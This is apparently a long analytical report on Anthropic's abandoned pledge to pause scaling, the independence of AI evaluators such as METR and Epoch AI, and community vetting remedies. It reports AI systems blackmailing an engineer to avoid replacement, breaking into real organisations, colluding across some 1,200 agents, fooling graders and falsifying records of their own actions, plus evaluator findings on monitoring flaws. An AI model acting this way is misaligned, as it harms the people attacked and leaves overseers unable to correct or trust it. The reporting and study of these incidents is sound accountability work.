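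There is less evidence about investors than about employees and their friends. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought Anthropic might have used its safety commitments to attract investors who cared about safety, but said he couldn't confirm it. Thomas would not discuss fundraising but pointed out that the first round closed well before the scaling policy existed. Bloom's memory and Thomas's admission make it likely that staff gave the assurance in some form, but they don't establish what the founders told Tallinn, Moskovitz or any other investor.

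Whatever people heard about Anthropic no longer describes the company. By April 2026, thezvi regarded Claude Opus 4.6 and the programming tool Claude Code as "very clearly the frontier".

### The old promise to pause

Anthropic put its next major assurance in writing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023. The policy sorted models by how dangerous they were and set stricter safeguards for the more dangerous ones. In it, the company wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements.

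Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Some people outside the company also relied on the commitment. Paul Christiano, whose organisation then housed the team that became METR, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that policies like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if a company could not build the safeguards in time, though he did not think they could replace regulation.

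The promise had an exception from the start. Anthropic said in 2023 that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception considerably. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the policy was conditional in principle, although most readers missed this and Anthropic did not correct them.

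Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still began by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### The terms since February 2026

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include most of the stronger safeguards, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy still requires the company to delay in two situations.

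| Situation | Old terms (version 2.2) | New terms (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards for a dangerous model | It will not train or release the model | It may proceed, but must publish its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks |
| A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, if it admits the overall risk and presses for regulation | It has no duty to delay |
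| Anthropic has a clear lead in "highly capable" models | The general rule applies | It will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Every close rival can make a strong safety case | The general rule applies | It will delay until it matches them |

A model is "highly capable" if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

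The two remaining duties would rarely apply in a close race. One applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, has adequate safeguards. Suppose four rivals are close behind and each independently has a 70% chance of showing that its safeguards are adequate. All four would succeed only 24% of the time. In the other 76% of cases, at least one would fail and Anthropic's duty to wait would not apply.

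In return, Anthropic took on new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must also keep a public list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but "not hard commitments", and report on its progress. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

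Anthropic (2026) has amended the policy three times since then. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which adds little as a promise, since every company is free to do so. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

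### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. In May 2025 it added safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later, after helping to fund a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned towards competition and growth, and away from safety rules. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company, as the research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

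The company could have kept the promise in name by defining those later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it said this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. It was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Karnofsky adds that the old policy did harm. Because a high rating could force the company to stop, staff felt pressure to rate their own models as less capable than they were. Strict targets also led engineers to work more on a few conspicuous security measures and perhaps less on many duller ones. He says the company's leaders see a reasonable chance that its models will reach the next thresholds within two years, and he sees no way to have the necessary security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. He thinks such a pause would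 be a mistake unless competitors paused too, and says the aim was never to get responsible companies to slow down alone.

These are serious arguments, and the one about ambiguous thresholds is probably right. But they also confirm that Anthropic gave up the promise at about the time that keeping it was likely to become expensive. And if the old rules encouraged people to underrate the models, as Karnofsky's remark about staff suggests, outsiders have less reason to rely on the ratings Anthropic published under them.

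### Whether it broke a promise

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted "on its own terms" the reasoning that if OpenAI is going to release something dangerous anyway, Anthropic adds little danger by releasing a similar model. But he objected to the company's claim that it "cannot" commit to certain safeguards by itself, arguing that "will not" would be more accurate. He concluded that voluntary commitments do not work, since the company that seemed most serious about them had given up its own. Transformer's main funder is the organisation that Karnofsky used to help run, so at least in this case the community's close ties did not prevent sharp criticism.

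Kaplan denied that the company had made "any kind of U-turn". Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it did so openly, before it had to decide whether to pause for any model. Karnofsky always regarded the original as a first draft and was frustrated that people treated it as sacred, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

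Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. He also quotes a public exchange from the policy's early days, in which someone complained that Anthropic did not make clear when it would stop. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Thomas also thinks critics have taken the exchange out of context. But he agrees that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its employees, himself included, made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and says this showed "pretty poor judgement".

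Anthropic's right to amend the policy is a weak defence. If a company can cancel a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, the promise protects nobody. Anthropic also did not present this one to the British government as a provisional draft. People who joined or supported the company because of the promise have a fair complaint. There is much less evidence that Anthropic's leaders made it in bad faith. They put real effort into the safeguards it required, and they announced the change before they had a model they wanted to release.

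Critics disagree about what Anthropic should have done. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy because it was unworkable, but should still answer for having made it. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably, because they think it would be worse for a company to leave in place a promise it did not intend to honour. They still wish Anthropic had guaranteed a minimum level of staff or funding for its safety goals, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

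One of thezvi's readers was troubled that the community criticised Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more harshly than it criticised OpenAI, which the reader thought took safety much less seriously. If so, companies may learn that it is safer to promise nothing. Karnofsky similarly worries that people will become afraid to admit mistakes. But thezvi thinks public anger was the only thing that could have enforced the commitments, so it makes little sense to cite that anger as a reason for having fewer of them.

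### Conduct that cost Anthropic something

Anthropic regularly publishes unflattering information about itself and its models. In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed some required evaluations three days late, and that others omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In May 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test when it learned that another model would replace it. In February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its best model could do the work of a junior AI researcher.

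A company that cared only about its image might publish some of this. Alarming results make a model look powerful and its maker look candid, and admitting a three-day delay does the company almost no harm. The February statement was riskier, because crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, however, the new policy removed both the threshold and the obligation, so the result ended up doing the company little harm. The result is unlikely to have prompted the change, since, according to Thomas, employees had been discussing such a policy since January 2025 and had seen similar drafts for at least three months.

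Anthropic has also changed its rules at other convenient moments. On 14 May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its next security level had to stop, and it put that level into effect the same month. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, it reported that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed that threshold. Both changes may have been improvements. Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion by stating each time whether the new model would also have passed under the old wording.

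The disclosure of 30 July 2026 was more damaging. Anthropic revealed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had released ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

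Even a company that cared only about its image, and would have preferred to say nothing, might have disclosed the breaches because it didn't expect them to stay secret. The victims could have traced the attacks, and Hugging Face had gone public two weeks earlier about the attack by OpenAI's agents. Suppose a careful company would make such a disclosure 90% of the time, and one concerned only with appearances 60% of the time. Someone who started at 50% should then be only 60% confident that Anthropic is the careful kind. It would help more to know when its staff first learned of the breaches. If they found out in late July, the company disclosed them promptly, but if they knew in April, it waited until staying silent had become dangerous.

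On 31 August, Anthropic reported in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its training for several weeks. The pause applied to the riskier settings for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pausing slows the development of new models, so it is better evidence of a real commitment to safety than a published report. But the pause covered only part of the company's training and followed the company's own accidents. OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause on 18 August, so Anthropic risked falling behind less than it would have in the spring. A company that only wanted to look safe could have done the same to protect itself from regulators and lawsuits.

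Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as public relations. In February 2026, the same week it dropped its promise to pause, the company refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or to force it to comply under emergency powers, and were reportedly considering ending all its government contracts. Amodei replied that the company could not agree "in good conscience". The refusal won admirers, including Transformer and thezvi, but Anthropic could not have known that their approval would outweigh the loss of its government business. The refusal is good evidence that the company's leaders will sometimes put a principle above money. But that principle was about how governments use AI, and refusing one customer is much easier for an AI company than falling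 behind its competitors.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

On one reading, Anthropic's leaders care about safety and make compromises that they think reduce the danger. On the other, they are only as careful as their reputation requires. Most of the record fits both readings, partly because sincere people in a race would also tend to keep the easier promises and drop the hardest ones. The evidence so far somewhat favours the first reading, mainly because of the Pentagon dispute, but it comes from cases in which caution did not threaten the company's place among the leading AI developers.

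In his post on the policy, thezvi promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it pauses for an extended period and significantly sets itself back by doing so. The August pause probably doesn't meet that condition, since it was partial and lasted only weeks. A long delay to a leading model while competitors released theirs would meet it more clearly, provided no recent accident or investigation explained the delay. The absence of such a pause would prove less, because Anthropic now says openly that stopping alone would usually be a mistake.

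Anthropic's safety goals are an earlier test. The company has promised to avoid lowering a goal merely because it cannot meet it. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two goals, one of which was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Its first serious failure to meet a goal will be more informative. A careful company would report the failure plainly and keep the goal, while one managing its image would be more likely to redefine it. The outside reviews will likewise be more informative once a reviewer has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about something important and the company has changed its plans as a result. Its offer to embed outside evaluators could lead to such a disagreement sooner.

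Former employees may also provide evidence. Anthropic says in its policy that no agreement with staff will stop them from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the agreement exists. If it keeps to that, former employees' silence will be more reassuring than it was at OpenAI before 2024. Many of them still own shares, however, which gives them a financial reason to avoid criticizing the company.

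None of this would settle what the founders told their first backers about the frontier. Their messages to investors in 2021 and 2022 could settle it, but those may not become public without a lawsuit. OpenAI published its own early emails only after Musk sued it.

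## Epoch AI and METR: evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered to let outsiders check how they behave, but few organisations can do so. One is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Another non-profit, Epoch AI, measures how capable models are. Both non-profits have close ties to the AI safety community and are well regarded in it, and both need things that only AI companies can give them.

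### What an outside name is worth

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to make it look good. People trust results from a respected non-profit more because they assume it would have spoken up if it had found something wrong.

The result's value depends on whether that assumption is true. Suppose one new model in five has a serious flaw, and an evaluator finds such flaws 80% of the time. If the evaluator publishes everything it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 5%. If it leaves half of the flaws it finds out of its reports, the chance falls only to 13%, and readers can't tell which kind of evaluator wrote the report.

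An evaluator might hold back criticism of a company because the company pays it, or because it needs permission to test unreleased models. Its staff may also hope to work for the company one day. Someone who wants to be invited back may hold back without lying, by choosing a milder word or leaving a question for next time.

The companies also help decide what gets tested. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that AI developers play a major role in designing and marketing evaluations, so governments' growing use of these tests shifts power over AI policy. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, notes that safety-minded policy people like evaluations partly because the tests burden industry so little. The light burden also makes it easy for a company to agree to them.

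### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch was criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. Epoch had paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute problems, and the paper describing the benchmark did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, revealed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

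A contractor for Epoch, posting on LessWrong as Meemi, complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that nobody had told the contractors about the funding, even in December. Meemi believed some of the paper's named authors hadn't known either. Most contractors had thought the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Meemi argued that before agreeing to the work, they should have been told it might help a company build more capable models.

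Epoch AI confirmed much of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

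Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch acknowledged, however, that the contract had never stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch alone was therefore responsible for keeping that from them, though OpenAI can share the blame for what the public didn't know in November.

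OpenAI's staff said they had not trained on the problems or used them to guide the development of o3. Epoch's staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's project lead believed the reported score was accurate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 held-back problems.

Even that check could catch only large effects. If a model could solve 25% of such problems, its score on a random 50 would usually fall between 13% and 37%. It would have to score about 13 percentage points lower on the held-back problems than on the other 250 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

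The mathematicians lent their names to what they thought was an independent test, and OpenAI then used it to present a new product. The complaint is about this use of their credibility, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's score was wrong. Epoch replied that such a test is expensive to build, that it had approached several funders, and that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential. None of these reasons explains why it didn't tell the contributors about OpenAI's involvement.

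Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. It went further in *What is Epoch*, where it conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models, and promised to own its future benchmarks and offer all AI companies equal access to them. That promise did not cover Tier 4, the harder set of FrontierMath problems that Epoch was then preparing, which only OpenAI could see. Disclosure has also improved at Our World in Data, which republishes the scores. By 2026 it was telling readers that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

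### From measuring AI to building it

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, started a company called Mechanize. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise tasks, and its stated goal is to automate all work.

Critics in the AI safety community complained that safety-minded donors had in effect supported a capabilities company. The donors had funded Epoch's research to help people prepare for advanced AI, and the company's founders were now using the expertise they had gained at Epoch to bring it about sooner. The founders replied that automating work would make people much richer, and that they did not think faster progress would do harm.

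Their reply does not answer the donors' complaint, since someone can accept that automation would bring wealth and still not want to pay for it out of a safety budget. But the donors have a weak case that the founders acted in bad faith. Barnett had publicly argued in 2023 against a long pause in AI development, and a donor who asked could have learned the founders' views. Donors to a research group also have no right to control what its staff do afterwards.

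Measuring AI and improving it take much the same skills. Someone who can write a task that exposes an agent's weaknesses can also write one that trains them away, and AI companies will pay far more for the second than any charity will for the first. Epoch could change its contracts after FrontierMath, but no contract would have removed the temptation to take the better-paid work.

### METR's money and access

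METR has a stricter funding rule. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The rule addresses only part of that criticism, because it would not exclude a donor who had invested in Anthropic.

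METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It also needs access beyond the public versions, and the companies decide what it gets. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Using these answers was sensible, since OpenAI knew things about the model that no outside test could reveal, but it meant that METR's conclusion depended partly on what it was told by the company it was assessing.

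By May 2026 METR had obtained better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for a joint report on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. Each company could decide which pieces of its non-public evidence METR published, but METR said none had editorial control. The report documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved.

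### A test of METR's independence

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study what its agents had done. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is 91 pages long and contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks and worked together on ways to fool the program that marked them. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised that it went beyond their task. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

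So METR published unwelcome findings about OpenAI while depending on it for access. The test was fairly gentle, because the attack was already public and OpenAI had good reason to be seen cooperating. OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to seven questions and a few weeks of activity, and nearly all of the evidence came from a single week. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own systems, its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The agents had been hacking through other systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

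OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could state whether anything important was missing, and it wrote that nothing was, apart from gaps it had marked in the text. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR admitted that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It had worried that a harsh report might stop developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission speaks well of METR's honesty, but it also confirms that the dependence affected the report.

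METR also relied on OpenAI for its tools. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because three people could not read some 1,300 very long transcripts in the time they had. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident, did most of the reading. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it often accepted the agents' excuses. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not question the model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

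On LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* mostly admired the researchers but criticised the terms they worked under. One wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, and that OpenAI had got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when they said their data were incomplete, and that the public would otherwise have had only the company's own account. That account, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, described METR and Redwood's work as an "independent report".

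A second project was a harder test because it could reveal problems the public didn't know about. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. They found the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions, and published this on 22 October under tighter terms. OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

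### The people on the inside

An evaluator also needs the company's employees to talk to it. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, was one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October. He said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

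OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had sent this person disappearing messages. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

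Disappearing messages are common among people who work on sensitive subjects, so they prove little, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. Whoever is right, employees have a new reason to keep their answers to METR short, and no agreement between METR and OpenAI can fully make up for that.

### The case against evaluation regimes

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, argues that AI evaluation as a whole does harm, and criticises METR, Apollo Research (another non-profit evaluator) and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its author also has an interest, as an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and recommends that donors fund it instead.

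The author first objects that testing changes nothing unless somebody must act on the results. Apollo's published strategy assumes regulations will require outside audits and a response to worrying findings. The author says no such regulations exist, and that no outside evaluation has ever led to a model being blocked or delayed.

The author also thinks the burden of proof should fall on developers, who should have to show that their work is safe because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evaluators instead let development continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The British institute says its tests are not meant to designate any system as safe, but the author believes people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the risk is not urgent.

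The author also questions the evaluators' independence, since companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. According to the author, insiders have admitted they would lose access if they criticised a company publicly. METR's chief executive once told an interviewer that its work so far had not provided "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to warn anyone. Staff also move between the companies and the evaluators. METR's chief executive came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and the British institute's technology chief used to lead a team at OpenAI.

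Several readers answered that relevant laws do exist, including the European Union's AI Act and new statutes in California and New York. One said the EU act's code of practice requires outside evaluations for the most serious risks. Others thought the author had the order backwards, since legislators can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to perform. One compared this with American drug regulation. Until 1962, the government did not make manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. That requirement built on decades of weaker rules and followed a public outcry over a disaster.

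The readers who mentioned these laws have the stronger argument, although the author is right that a finding matters little if nobody has to respond to it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are poor counterexamples because they followed its own accidents. One reader sympathised on the burden of proof but noted that anyone who wants a new law has to persuade legislators first, and evaluations can help with that.

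The sharpest dispute was about personal ties. The author had mentioned that Amodei once shared a house with Christiano, who later worked for the US government's AI institute. One reader called this innuendo about something from nine years earlier, and another said that critics should judge people by what they do. The author replied that companies can hide what they do more easily than who their friends are, so outsiders have to use both kinds of evidence. A third reader wanted at least some evaluators who had never belonged to the same social circle, which would be useful regardless of who is right about the shared house.

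METR's August report is the best evidence against the claim that evaluators cannot criticise companies, though the footnote about its judgement calls best supports a milder version of that claim. METR now also wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

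### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which was supposed to solve part of this problem. The evaluators could also check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments.

Six days later Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, and said it would pay for the work itself. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the same day more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic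 since December 2025. A damning report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture money as well.

Anthropic acknowledged some of the weaknesses. It said that in the long run the money should come from governments or a shared pool. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic also agreed to give METR's staff access to its offices and internal tools. It told employees to share information with them, except on subjects such as the design of its models. METR had planned to cover its own costs in any such arrangement, which makes it a more credible choice than Accenture.

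OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators are narrower. METR had proposed a broad survey but will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi thinks looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

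Mikita Balesni, who was fired along with Korbak, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside evaluators negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating, since Altman's pledge should have settled the matter, and wrote that "nobody had a good answer."

Leaders of the main AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September that commits them to independent external auditors. The companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine and tell the public. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as a way of meeting the accord. If those agreements are enough, a company can satisfy the accord with evaluators it picked, working on questions it agreed to in advance.

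In all these arrangements the developer chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. An evaluator that funds its own work has less to lose from a bad report, but it can still lose its access. The developer does not have to fix anything, delay a release or even reply. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants to change part of this with a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

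METR's next difficult case may be Anthropic, whose break-ins to three organisations it was investigating in October.

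## Vetting, membership and culture: the proposed remedies and their costs

Better access for evaluators would help people judge AI companies, but it would not have helped with Gleb Tsipursky or Sam Bankman-Fried. Members of these communities have also proposed checking people before trusting them, drawing a firmer line around who belongs, changing how they talk about each other, and no longer hosting and funding people whose work they doubt. Any of these could interrupt a respectability cascade, but all of them would also burden honest people.

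### Checking donors and founders

Within days of FTX's bankruptcy, Fodor (2022), in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA*, blamed a long neglect of governance. He listed earlier failures, including a theft of more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute in 2009, and poor record-keeping and board oversight at the Centre for Effective Altruism between 2016 and 2019. He wrote that many EA organisations began as groups of like-minded people with big ambitions and little career experience. His list is weak evidence of a single cause, because he claimed no inside knowledge and a theft has little in common with poor record-keeping. The Centre also publishes a page about its own mistakes. But the outside audits and stronger boards he recommended would have helped in most of these cases, whatever the cause.

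Most proposals for vetting involve one of four checks.

| Check | Who would do it | What it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking into a donor's or founder's past conduct and accounts | Funders and charities, before the first grant or gift | The first endorsement, which later supporters copy | Staff time and lost donations |
| Keeping a shared record of complaints | Someone whom several groups trust | A fresh start in another city or organisation | Libel risk and false accusations |
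| Conflict-of-interest rules | Boards and grantmakers | Linked endorsements that look independent | Fewer knowledgeable people can take part |
| Protecting people who report | Employers and funders | Silence that outsiders mistake for approval | The accused may learn too little to answer |

Animal advocacy already has a working example. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, uses a checklist to review each charity's workplace policies and surveys its staff. In a 2022 review of one charity, between one and three employees reported harassment or discrimination in the past year, and all of them said the charity had handled it badly. The charity's leaders acknowledged the reports and said they had created new posts to address the problems, and donors could read both sides before giving. One EA Forum commenter credited EA with driving bad actors out of animal advocacy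 by making grants depend on such practices, although funders have published little about what they did.

A funder can ask these questions because the charity needs its money, but the same need makes it hard for a charity to question its own donor. If a charity's finance officer discovers that the largest donor's company has no working board and objects, her colleagues may lose their jobs, and the donor can give to another charity that asks fewer questions. She can object most freely before the charity has spent any of the money. Several charities could also share the cost of an outside accountant, so that no single charity has to risk offending the donor. They could not force him to open his books, but they would learn something if he refused.

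One critic of EA's response to FTX considered giving more power to the Centre's community health team, which handles complaints, but doubted that the team would have noticed what investors and accountants missed. It probably would have missed the stolen deposits too, but a charity can act on former colleagues' distrust of a donor without proving a crime.

The same critic suggested a rule that would take less work: if Alice thinks a project is good and Bob thinks it is harmful, everyone should give Bob's view more weight than they do now. This would stop a single enthusiast from starting a cascade, but it would also let one rival or pessimist block a good project.

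Conflict-of-interest rules are hard to follow in a small field. If each qualified reviewer had close ties to a third of all applicants, about 70% of random three-person panels would include someone with a close tie to a given applicant. A funder could bring in outside reviewers, who would know less about the work, or let the usual reviewers decide and publish their ties. Disclosure takes little effort and stops readers from counting a married couple's views as two independent opinions, but it doesn't give them a second independent opinion.

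### Complaints, libel and false accusations

A shared record of complaints would help most with someone who moves from group to group. Five groups may each hear one complaint and dismiss it as a misunderstanding, but anyone who saw all five would worry.

The case of ialdabaoth, a longtime LessWrong user, shows how hard it is to create such a record. In 2018, people accused him of serious misconduct. As far as the site's moderators knew, he neither admitted nor denied it, and he stopped posting. Several groups in the community investigated, and most decided to exclude him. According to *ialdabaoth is banned* (Vaniver, 2019), none of them published its findings, mainly because the volunteers, unlike a judge or jury, could be sued for libel. The volunteers also had no clear mandate, much as MacAskill felt he had none to ban Tsipursky from the EA Forum in 2016.

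Their silence left other groups to guess. A LessWrong user in Berlin said that only the links commenters had posted gave him a good basis for deciding what to do if ialdabaoth turned up there. A confidential register, kept by someone who answers organisers' questions, might have given him as much information with less legal risk. Some risk would remain, since a false statement can be defamatory even if it is made to only one other person.

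A register would also contain innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of founders are dishonest, and that a complaints process flags 80% of them and 10% of honest founders. Out of 1,000 founders, it would flag 24 dishonest ones and 97 honest ones, so four in five people on the list would be innocent. Requiring a second complaint, equally reliable and independent of the first, would reduce that share to about a third, but complaints are seldom independent when everyone has the same friends.

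Publishing complaints lets the accused answer, but the answer may come late. In September 2023, *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* aired complaints about Nonlinear, an organisation in the AI safety community, which disputed them. More than three months later, in December, *Effective Aspersions* criticised the investigation behind the first post. Both posts were popular on the EA Forum, receiving 432 and 350 points respectively, but anyone who made a decision about Nonlinear that autumn could have read only the first.

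Casual accusations can be made against the wrong people. One LessWrong commenter accused the Centre for Effective Altruism of editing members of Leverage Research, a group with a poor reputation, out of its photographs. Julia Wise, who worked at the Centre, wrote to say that the commenter had the wrong organisation. The commenter published a correction saying that the pictures had been on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that was then part of the same legal entity.

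People who report misconduct need protection most when the accused is dangerous. Vaniver observed that people can easily ask what others think of Carol if she is merely incompetent and annoying, but asking about Bob is much harder if he may be silencing his enemies, so the worse Bob is, the less people hear about him. A confidential channel would help, and so would a written promise that nobody will lose a grant or a job for using it. But Bob can't answer a complaint if he doesn't know what it is. An outside investigator could see all the evidence and tell him the substance of the complaint without naming anyone, though in a community this small he might guess who complained.

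### Open or closed membership

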